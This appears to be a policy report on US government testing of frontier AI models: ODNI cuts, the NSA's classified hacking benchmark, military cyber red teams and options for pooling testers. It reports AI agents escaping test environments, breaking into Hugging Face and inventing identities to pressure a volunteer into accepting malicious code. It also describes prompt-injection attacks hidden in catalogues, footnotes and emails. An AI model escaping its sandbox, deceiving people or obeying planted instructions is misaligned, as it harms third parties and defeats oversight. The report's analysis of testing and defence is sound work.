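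Trump had asked Pulte to carry out an "immediate and needed downsizing", according to the Miami Herald's *Trump says he is seeking permanent US intelligence chief with security experience*. Within days Pulte had fired six people and sent 45 back to their home agencies. A source told CBS News that these people had no tasks or outdated ones (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*). But *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a senior official went on leave as the cuts reached the office's coordinating work.

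On 28 July, hours before the Senate was due to vote on Clayton, Pulte announced a fifth round of dismissals and a total staff reduction of about 30%. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* that Pulte did not disclose how many people this affected. Sakellariadis and Svirnovskiy (2026) estimate in *Pulte boasts about dramatic ODNI cuts as he nears the end* that the number could exceed 300, which would imply a little over 1,000 staff before the cuts and perhaps 700 afterwards.

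Trump has called the office "unnecessary and or too big", and a small office might be enough for AI testing. Ten capable people could write a good standard for red-teaming, and an analyst who goes back to the CIA still works for the government. But the people on loan were especially useful for coordination, because they knew how their home agencies worked and whom to call there. Directive 505 also gives the community's chief AI officer 24 separate duties, several of them ongoing, such as chairing the council and tracking waivers. These news reports don't show how many of the people who left worked on AI, so the damage to the coordination of AI testing could be anything from slight to severe.

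Clayton has started making sweeping changes to undo the work of the last two directors, according to *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026). In November, NBC News reported that he was asking some former staff to return (relayed by Political Wire in *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts*, 2026). So far he has mostly asked people who had been on loan from other agencies, whom a joint red team would need most.

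### Clayton's second job

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton. The announcement followed a meeting with the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump assigned the force to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI. It will consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others, and report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

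Fortune names three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune's account of the mandate does not mention model testing or a deadline for a report. Two weeks later, the force was focusing on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026).

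The new role takes Clayton well beyond the usual work of a DNI, but Clayton's legal powers have not grown to match. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes this wider work as broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

| | As DNI | As head of the Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Acts of Congress | The president's announcement |
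| Who must follow Clayton's rules | The intelligence agencies, within the limits of the law | Nobody, unless the president or another official gives the order |
| Possible contribution to red-teaming | Testing standards, budget guidance and research | Agreements between departments and access to the president |
| How the authority can end | Congress changes the law | The president loses interest or dissolves the force |

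Clayton cannot use the first job to fill the gaps in the second. Congress specified that the testing standards it asked for in December 2025 do not affect any part of the government outside the intelligence community. Clayton could only try to persuade the Federal Trade Commission or the Commerce Department to adopt them.

Persuasion could achieve a good deal with these members. Michael's office supervises the CDAO and has authority over developmental testing at the Pentagon. Kupor's agency is responsible for the reserve of outside AI experts that NSPM-11 calls for. Clayton can set standards for the intelligence agencies. Together, the three could assemble much of what a shared red team needs without a new law, but they would still need the Secretary of Defense to release the NSA's testers.

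## What does the National Security Agency do in testing frontier models?

The NSA helps write a classified test of how well companies' AI models can hack, and its director decides which models do well enough to count as "covered frontier models". The June 2026 executive order created both jobs and also lets developers give the government access to such models before release. The White House said it had finished the programme's rules by the 1 August deadline, but it has kept them secret. As of early December 2026, the government does not seem to have publicly named any covered models or published any results. The test measures only hacking, so it cannot show whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or misbehave without being asked.

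### The AI Security Center

In September 2023, General Paul Nakasone, who then led the NSA, announced the AI Security Center, which would bring together the agency's AI efforts. According to The Record's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*, it is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defence contractors, technology companies and other departments.

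The AI Security Center's purpose was at first mainly protective. The U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* lists best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks, all meant to help security agencies and defence contractors adopt AI safely. NSM-25 added classified cyber testing in 2024, and the benchmark in the June 2026 order involves much the same work with more agencies.

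The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 gave the center a basis in law. According to ETO AGORA's summary, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, the center must write guidance on countering attacks against AI and promote secure adoption of AI in national security systems and the defence industry. Neither duty requires it to test a company's model. Under an earlier bill, summarised in ETO AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505*, the center would also have provided a research test bed and ensured that qualified researchers could use companies' proprietary models. That bill, which would have created the kind of shared facility that small agencies lack, lapsed.

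In the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, Congress told the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*. Lawfare identifies the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center as the unit responsible.

The center is now called the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*. On 20 October 2026 it published guidance with CISA, the cybersecurity agency of the Department of Homeland Security, and with a NIST body that appears to be CAISI under a new name. The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent does something with real consequences that its user did not intend, such as getting around network restrictions, moving sensitive data or breaking into a system (NSA, 2026). It recommends ten voluntary practices for organisations that train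 or test AI agents.

The center also works with CAISI on evaluations. NIST (2026) said in May 2026 that, under CAISI's agreements with developers, evaluators from across the government may join its tests, some of which can take place in classified settings. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. An NSA specialist can therefore help test a company's model without leaving the NSA, a modest form of pooling.

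Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, which helps it measure their ability accurately. A model that could break into 80 out of 100 computers might score only 10 in its commercial version because it refused most of the requests. Officials who relied on that score would underestimate what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

### How the executive order works

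The process in section 3 of the order has six steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They consult NIST and several White House officials.
2. The same agencies choose the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
4. The NSA Director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
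5. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
6. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is partly to help operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before criminals get hold of something similar.

The Treasury's role in helping to run a hacking test may stem from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement in AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it was so good at finding unknown software flaws. Horizon reports that Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks that same day and has been one of the most active officials on AI ever since.

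In the order, the White House counted the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come much earlier than its public launch. News reports often count them back from the public launch instead. According to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, leaked accounts of an earlier draft said companies would hand over models 90 days before the public launch. The final version is weaker, though perhaps by less than the difference between 90 and 30 days. If trusted partners received a model six weeks before everyone else, the government could have it for up to 72 days before the launch. However, 30 days is a maximum, so a developer who offered the model for one weekend would also be following the order.

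The White House ruled out using section 3 to create any compulsory licence or permit for new models, but critics doubt that the arrangement is wholly voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who objects that the NSA applies the label through a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The order does not include an appeal. But the NSA can hardly run its benchmark on an unreleased model on a company's own servers without the company's cooperation, so a developer can in practice avoid the label before release by not taking part. Once a model is on sale, the NSA can test it like any other customer.

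A developer breaks no rule by declining to take part in the NSA programme, but the possibility of export controls adds to the pressure to join. The order does not restrict such controls, and the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) considers a covered model "a strong candidate" for them. Developers would also know that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on their security before they became available again, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

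### Why a benchmark is not a red team

The real benchmark is secret, so this example is invented. Suppose the NSA sets up 100 computers, each with a known weakness, and gives a model one hour to break into each. The model's score is the number of computers it breaks into, and the threshold is 60. Every model takes the same test, which can run overnight with little human help.

A red team would start with the version of the model the public will use and try to get it to attack a hospital. One tester might claim to be the hospital's security contractor. Another might split the attack into ten requests that each look harmless, or hide instructions in a file the model has to read.

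The two methods can rank models differently. A model that scores 70 but that nobody can talk into attacking a stranger may be safer to release than one that scores 50 and helps anyone who repeats the request. The score is most useful for deciding which models deserve a red team's time. When testers are scarce, an automatic test could keep them from spending weeks on a model that can barely hack. However, the order doesn't mention red-teaming, so agencies could spend the 30 days on it or on more benchmarks. The joint red-team exercises in NSPM-11 are a separate arrangement meant to protect companies' technology.

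A fixed threshold also leads to mistakes when a model's ability is close to it. In the invented test, a model that succeeds 55% of the time on such tasks would still reach 60 in about 18% of attempts at the benchmark, and one that succeeds 65% of the time would fall short in about one attempt in eight. Repeating the test would reduce these errors, but it would not correct a score that was too low because the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time. A developer who can't see the test can't check for either problem.

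### The programme since August

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework under which companies submit models was "complete by the deadline". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials went through the framework with companies the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms also attended. The White House did not let the companies copy or photograph the framework.

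Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people at these meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), a covered model is closed-source, has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and presents national security risks. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment where employees have limited access and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several offices carry out the review and prefer versions that are nearly ready for release.

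This definition is hard to reconcile with the order, under which a model qualifies by passing a threshold on a benchmark. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. In September, one person told Axios that the government's definition amounted to "you know what I mean". Perhaps the framework tells companies which models to bring in, and the classified benchmark then determines which ones qualify. If so, a company still has to guess whether to bring in its model.

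The rest took longer than the deadline implied. In mid-August the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 9 September, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) listed open questions that included how to approach the government and who reviews the models.

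The NSA's clearest public statement came on 27 August, when its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system or receiving it for security tests. Kosiba named no companies and did not say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. His remark shows that the NSA was keen and that talks were under way, but it is weak evidence that the programme was working.

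The better-documented cases of government review happened before the framework existed. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched the model on 26 June to about 20 partners that the government had approved. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. On 21 July Google said that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. These cases show that large developers will cooperate, at least when the alternative might be export controls. It isn't clear from them what the NSA tested or found.

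OpenAI's Astra, the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cyber risk, looks like an obvious candidate for the label. The government does not seem to have said publicly whether Astra is covered, and a designation could be classified.

Officials withheld the framework, citing national security and saying that the document was still changing, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called for a "flexible, adaptable structure" because he thought ordinary regulation would be out of date within 48 hours. Secrecy about the benchmark itself is easy to defend, since a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them.

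The case for hiding the procedure is much weaker. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a public records request for the framework. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies also faced a lawsuit by early September. An unpublished procedure also can't help other agencies, because a civilian department that wants to rely on an NSA review needs to know what the reviewers checked, even if it never sees the score.

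The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether foreign governments could qualify. If a bank gets a powerful model a month before its competitors, it can repair its systems first. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that NIST publish criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA. Liu also objects that the NSA Director both helps set the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check.

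Fewer results may be coming from the civilian side as well. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

A separate accord with companies has made faster public progress. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They settled the dates with the Super Intelligence Force, which the DNI chairs. The accord is voluntary, sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and does not depend on the NSA's benchmark.

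### Dangers that the benchmark misses

The largest omission is biology. A model could do badly at hacking and still explain how to make a pathogen more contagious. The order gives no task to the Energy Department, whose laboratories have the most expertise on several of these weapons. CAISI's mandate includes biological risks, but its role in frontier testing has become uncertain. Horizon notes that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon, though many people doubt this.

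The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a model will hack without being told to, only how well it can hack when instructed. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 showed why this matters. In July, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be working in an isolated test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their own models during testing.

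Britain's AI Security Institute then found that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) describes the worst case, in which an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. If such behaviour appears in 8% of runs, a tester who tries a task ten times has about a 43% chance of missing it.

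The framework that officials showed companies in August had no process for reporting such incidents publicly. The NSA's October guidance addresses these incidents directly, but only as advice to the organisations that run the tests.

**Open-weight models.** The order refers only to "AI models", but the White House left open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, out of the framework. On the same day, Cairncross said that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. Officials told companies that they might include open models later. The NSA can test a published model without anyone's permission, so the exclusion may change little for foreign models, but it matters more for American ones. Testing before release would be most valuable for open-weight models, because a company can withdraw or repair a closed model after launch, but nobody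 can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

The 30-day period depends on a planned release date, which a developer that uses a powerful model only for its own research doesn't have. This gap seems serious, because one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased. The preference for nearly finished versions widens the gap, since a company may have used a model internally for months before it reaches that stage. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, wants developers to disclose any system at or above their own state of the art, at any stage of development.

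### Commercial models on the most secret networks

The NSA also wants to use these models itself. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency has been trying out versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute over export controls, so government restrictions on a company can interrupt the government's own work.

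Horizon describes a new joint task at the NSA and Cyber Command to study how to deploy leading commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. The two organisations announced the task internally, and the AI Security Center provides technical expertise. General Joshua Rudd leads both organisations, which should make it fairly easy to combine their staff. Neither seems to have published the task's schedule or findings.

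The study will need a different kind of testing from the hacking benchmark. A developer normally monitors its model for misuse and fixes faults from its own servers. It can't do either on an isolated classified network, so the government has to monitor for misuse and bring in each new version by hand.

The NSA's material adds a further danger, because a model that sorts intercepted messages routinely reads text written by foreign governments. In the supply chatbot example, an attacker had to get a doctored catalogue in front of the model. A government that suspected the NSA was using a model this way could put an instruction to it in an ordinary email and wait for the NSA to collect it. A high score on the benchmark would not show whether the model would obey, but a red team could find out by planting such messages before the model goes into use.

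## What do the military's cyber red teams show about pooling scarce testers?

The military's cyber red teams show that testers from separate organisations can work together if they meet common standards. The teams belong to different services and agencies, but the NSA certifies them and US Cyber Command allows them to attack military networks. Common standards do not create more testers, though, and Pentagon reports from 2022 to 2026 still described a shortage. Some of the organisations tested have also left known flaws in place. AI red-teaming could borrow much of this system, but AI failures are harder to reproduce, recognise and fix.

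### How a team gets permission to attack

*DOD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), an instruction from the Pentagon's chief information officer, sets out the main rules. Other teams probe military systems, but only teams with both the NSA's certificate and Cyber Command's accreditation count as cyber red teams.

If the Air Force wants to set up a new red team, its leaders nominate the team, and NSA evaluators score how well it can imitate a real adversary and whether it can do so safely. The NSA then sends a recommendation to Cyber Command, which makes the final decision. Safety matters because even routine steps can do damage. In one weapons test, testers crashed an entire system by running a simple scan, according to Lawfare's *Summary* of a government audit.

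The two approvals are less independent than they look, because the same general leads both organisations. The NSA also seems to have a red team, since the instruction gives its director the same duties as the heads of agencies with red teams. The better safeguard is probably the chief information officer, who settles disputes over certification and accreditation.

Even an accredited team needs the official responsible for a network to authorise each event. A team that enters another organisation's part of the network also needs explicit permission from Cyber Command. An Army team could therefore test the air base's network only if both the Air Force and Cyber Command agreed.

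Every team must be able to do three jobs unless the chief information officer grants a waiver. As a "tester", it attacks a system the military is still buying, sometimes with the engineers watching. As an "assessor", it attacks a live network in secret. As an "aggressor", it plays the enemy in an exercise, at a pace that suits what the trainees need to learn. This requirement makes teams easier to swap, but it keeps out a small team that does only one job well.

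Because red teams attack in secret, a defender who spots an intruder has to find out quickly whether it is a red team or a foreign spy. A few "trusted agents" on the defending side therefore know about the operation. They sign non-disclosure agreements and are not allowed to tell colleagues when the attack starts or which accounts it will use. Cyber Command tracks all the teams' activity. A client can book a team directly for a self-contained test, but must go through Cyber Command if the work might overlap with that of the military's operational cyber forces.

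Afterwards, the team reports each flaw, how it exploited the flaw and how this affected the mission. The organisation it attacked must write a plan with dates for correcting the problems, and a senior security official tracks progress and reports it to Cyber Command and the NSA. The organisation must also destroy any lists of the internet addresses the team used, because its defenders could otherwise do well next time just by blocking them.

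The rules require an answer to every finding, but not a repair. An organisation can report that it has decided to accept a flaw.

### How the teams share people and tools

The Department of Defense tells the NSA to run a forum where red teams exchange intelligence and attack techniques. Cyber Command sets minimum training standards, partly so that members of one team can reinforce another. The command must also develop a common approval process for the teams' software, so that an accredited team doesn't need a separate security authorisation for its tools. Without one, a visiting team might not be allowed to use its tools.

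The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has done some of the most ambitious pooling. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, a chapter of its report for fiscal 2023, describes a roughly six-month mission in which three red teams worked across several regions to support two exercises. Each team attacked its own assigned parts of the network, with targets based on real intelligence. In missions like this, the teams hand over the access they gain to the red teams that play the enemy in the exercise. An ordinary exercise or test lasts only a week or two, too short for the slow reconnaissance a patient spy would carry out.

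DOT&E also draws on the Advanced Cyber Operations team, a group of the most experienced operators, who come from certified red teams, national laboratories, universities and companies. In fiscal 2023 they helped test the F-35 fighter and networks used by special operations forces, and they reinforced ordinary red teams. The team closely resembles the community of testers that NSCAI proposed in 2021.

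DOT&E pays red teams to take part in exercises, which gives it more influence than a coordinator who can only call meetings, even though it does not command most of the testers. Anyone who wants to pool AI testers across agencies would probably need a budget too.

The cyber system has the advantage of operating almost entirely inside one department. The only real exception is the Coast Guard, which the instruction covers even while the service belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. A pool that included the Treasury or the Energy Department would have to rely on agreements instead of the Secretary of Defense's orders.

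### Common standards and empty posts

In a 2020 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General recommended a joint analysis of how many cyber red teams the department needed and how large each should be. It also called for baseline training standards and tools. So the department apparently had not settled how many testers it needed, years after it began certifying teams.

The 2024 instruction responds to several of these points. For example, it calls for a recruitment plan and has organisations report unmet requests for red teams every year. Those reports provide a useful measure of scarcity that AI red-teaming does not seem to have. NSCAI argued that AI testers were scarce but did not count the tests that agencies wanted and failed to get.

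The shortage has lasted. In January 2022, Breaking Defense quoted a DOT&E report describing the red teams as "stretched thin by high demand" and unable to routinely imitate the most sophisticated attackers. In its fiscal 2023 chapter, DOT&E wrote that the teams had lost many of their mid-level and most expert operators over the previous several years, and that recovery would take many years. The teams could not match private-sector salaries. In March 2026, DOT&E was still asking in *Test and Evaluation Resources* for more red teams, fully staffed and trained. It also wanted cyber testers to know more about AI-based methods of attack and defence.

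It is hard to judge how severe the shortage is, because DOT&E has an interest in asking for more testers and these public reports do not give the number of vacancies. But the complaint has been consistent, and the workload seems to have grown. The programme listed 50 events for fiscal 2023, and DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts more than 70 for fiscal 2025, although the categories changed in between.

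Cuts to DOT&E may hide some of the demand for red teams, because a shorter oversight list could shorten the queue without making any weapon safer. In May 2025 the office had 173 weapons on its list, and it removed 90 programmes after Hegseth ordered it to shrink, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of these programmes, but officials decided that others no longer needed oversight.

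Pooling helps with this kind of shortage only up to a point. Suppose five teams each need ten people but have only seven. A manager who could move all 35 people could assemble three full teams and keep five in reserve. That may well be better than five understaffed teams, particularly for a difficult target. But 15 posts would still be empty, and two of the five clients would have to wait.

### Flaws that nobody fixed

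A shortage of testers is not always the main problem. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined cyber tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. It found that nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing had flaws an enemy could use to disrupt their missions. A two-person team got into one weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

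The testers mostly used fairly simple tools. A few more experts would have found subtler flaws, but the military already had a long list of easy ones to fix. Even a good test achieves little if nobody acts on it. In one case, Lawfare notes, administrators had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities that an earlier assessment had identified. This was a single system, so it does not show what share of findings the department as a whole leaves unfixed.

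GAO found some understandable reasons for delay. Officials on one programme were supposed to install software patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch could take months. The testing was necessary because an error that would be a nuisance in an email system could be catastrophic in a missile. Some deployed systems can receive updates only when they return to certain places.

Other reasons were harder to defend. Until about 2014, programme offices tried to avoid cyber assessments by arguing that their weapons had no cybersecurity requirements. AI projects could easily make the same argument. If the contract for the air base's supply chatbot does not mention hidden instructions, its managers can say that a red team using a doctored catalogue is testing for something they never promised.

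Repeated testing seems to help. DOT&E reports that military commands almost always improve in later assessments, and that defenders at several commands stopped more attacks in fiscal 2023 than before. Red teams that got past the outer defences still usually succeeded. A shared AI red team that visited each agency only once would save testers' time but lose much of this benefit.

### How much carries over to AI

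Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red-teaming should develop as a specialised form of cyber red-teaming. They want cyber teams to add AI experts, and AI teams to adopt the methods that cyber teams have developed over decades. Several of these researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the Department of Defense funds.

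Cyber red teams and AI red teams now work largely apart. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 69 papers about cyber red-teaming and 99 about AI red-teaming. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none covered the preparation and scanning that normally come before a cyber attack. The review covers only published work, and military teams publish very little. In 2023, DOT&E was already planning to train red teams on AI models from the CDAO and was setting up a test range for such work.

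The best reason to combine the professions is that attackers use whichever route is easiest. To get a doctored catalogue in front of the supply chatbot, an attacker might first have to break into the supplier's website. Working separately, a cyber team could decide that the website holds nothing secret, an AI team could assume that nobody can alter the catalogue, and both would miss the attack.

AI testers could also learn from how cyber specialists handle findings. Before a test, a cyber red team and its host agree on rules of engagement, which cover the targets, the limits and who will hear about the results. AI testers often lack such agreements, and warnings don't always reach everyone who needs them. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found a way to extract a model's training data and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same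 weakness.

Some specialists argue instead that AI differs so much from ordinary software that it needs its own centres for reporting flaws and its own rules for testers. They worry that adopting cybersecurity's practices would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers do not distinguish between AI and ordinary software. That seems right for deliberate attacks, but it is less convincing for failures that involve no attacker, such as the biased medical answers that clinicians reported in the Pentagon's 2024 pilot.

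AI failures are also partly a matter of chance. A stolen password usually works every time or not at all, but a hidden instruction might fool a chatbot once in 50 attempts. If an attack fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed attempts. Software can run that many. A report that lists the attack as "unsuccessful" would be misleading unless it also gave the number of attempts.

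Many AI flaws have no patch. After more than a decade of research, image classifiers still have little protection against the kind of faint noise that caused one to label a panda as a gibbon. Cybersecurity has a few such problems too, including Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. Defenders respond by adding layers of protection that make an attack harder or limit the damage. For the supply chatbot, the safest option might be to give it no access to the hidden stock levels. This would change the software around the model, so it supports the case for including cyber specialists.

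It can also be hard to recognise a failure in an AI model. A tester who controls a weapon operator's screen has clearly succeeded, but when a model explains how to alter a virus, only a virologist can tell whether the explanation is dangerous or nonsense. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting chemists and virologists on weapons, and psychologists on harm to users' mental health. The two-person team that took over a weapon system in a day would need help with any of these subjects.

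Getting access to companies' systems may prove as hard as finding skilled testers. DOT&E reported in its fiscal 2023 chapter that the Pentagon could not independently assess the commercial clouds that hold some of its classified data, because it had too little access to the companies' infrastructure. The Pentagon's main cloud contracts already required such assessments. Certified AI red teams could face the same problem with models that run on a developer's own servers.

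### What a certificate for AI red teams would have to specify

The cyber scheme provides a usable outline, but most parts would need additions.

| Subject | Cyber red teams | Additions for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every team normally does all three jobs | Separate ratings for chatbots, image recognition and AI agents |
| Proof of skill | NSA scores the team's imitation of an adversary | Trials on models with planted flaws, counting false alarms as well as misses |
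| Permission | Network's authorising official, and sometimes Cyber Command | Developer's consent for tests on its servers; limits on what an AI agent may reach |
| Specialists | Trained cyber operators | Experts who can judge the model's answers |
| Report | Flaws, methods and effects on the mission | Model version, number of attempts and success rate |
| Follow-up | Plan with dates for corrections | Protection around flaws that have no patch; new tests when the model changes |

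Separate ratings make sense because methods transfer unevenly between kinds of AI, as the TrojAI contests showed. If an AI scheme copied the cyber rule and required every team to test every kind of AI, it would exclude good specialists when few are available.

The proof of skill would be the hardest part to design. Suppose the examiners plant ten flaws in a copy of the supply chatbot. One team finds eight but also reports six that do not exist, while another finds six and makes no false reports. The first team might be better for testing a weapon, where a missed flaw could kill someone, and the second for testing an office tool with few engineers to check reports. The examiners would also need new flaws for every trial, since candidates would soon learn the old ones.

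Examinations also take up experts' time, and a strict one could shrink the pool of testers at first. A common report format would be easier to start with, and agencies could agree on one before anyone issues a certificate.

The Department of Defense also has the NSA set standards for people who reinforce a certified team without belonging to it. An AI scheme could bring in a virologist for two weeks the same way, without requiring her to pass a hacking exam.

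## Which institutional models could pool AI red-teaming?

Agencies could pool AI red-teaming through a central hub, a federation of teams, an interagency task force, a lead laboratory, outside testers or a shared test range. Each exists in some form in the United States or Britain. The civilian AI Safety Institute set up the best American example, the TRAINS task force, in November 2024, and it was still growing in May 2026. All six are better at spreading skills and findings than at getting flaws fixed, because nobody below the president commands every agency that uses a given AI model, and the company that makes the model may not have to cooperate.

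### A flaw in a shared model

In a hypothetical case, the Army and the CIA license the same company's language model. The Army uses it on an ordinary network to summarise maintenance reports, while the CIA runs a copy on a classified network to sort foreign documents. An Army tester discovers that a sentence hidden in a document's footnotes can make the model leave a named place out of its summary. This is mostly a nuisance for the Army, but it could be serious for the CIA, because a foreign government could use the trick to keep a missile site out of the summaries that analysts read.

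Each agency can protect itself within a day by stripping the footnotes from documents before the model reads them. The Secretary of Defense can order the Army to do this, and the CIA's director can order the CIA to, but neither can instruct the other. A lasting repair requires retraining the model, which only the company can do. The company may have to wait, because NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that companies get the government's approval before materially changing a model that military or intelligence staff depend on.

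Without pooling, if the Army finds a flaw in a model that the CIA also uses, the Army tells the company, and the CIA learns of the flaw only when a corrected version arrives, if at all. The company knows that both are customers but might not be allowed to discuss one with the other.

### A central hub

The national hub that Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz proposed in 2020 seems never to have opened, so the best example is Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute, part of the science and technology department, employs its own researchers and tests leading models before and after release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how companies use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. It also lists the National Cyber Security Centre among the government experts who coordinate on national security. That centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's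 counterpart to the NSA.

Since November 2024 Britain has also had a Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership between the institute, GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and several universities. So a civilian body does most of the testing of companies' models, and the defence and intelligence agencies contribute what they know about attackers. GCHQ can do this without taking in the institute's testers or training its own hackers to be experts on every new model.

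A hub also gives foreign governments an obvious partner. In July 2026 the institute and CAISI jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that the model was released on 16 July and that its weights would be published by 27 July, so the two bodies apparently finished a first assessment within eleven days. Testing a secret military system would need many more permissions than testing Kimi K3, which was already on the market.

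Governments can share testing methods more easily than the systems they test. Ten governments, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, have institutes in a shared network. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance document in July.

A hub's weakness is that it may not know who needs its findings. In the invented case, the Army would send its report to an American hub, where staff would check a register of the models each agency runs and call the CIA that afternoon. But the CIA has a good reason to stay off the register, because a spy could use it to learn which models to attack. Without the CIA's entry, the report would stall at the hub, because the staff would understand the flaw but not know that an intelligence agency was exposed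 to it. Even with the entry, they could only advise the CIA to strip its footnotes.

### A federation of teams

The Pentagon has shared experts on software and hardware security this way for about a decade. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2014, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to create what became the Joint Federated Assurance Center. The center is a network of existing organisations, including the armed services, the NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites. Each keeps its own staff and laboratories.

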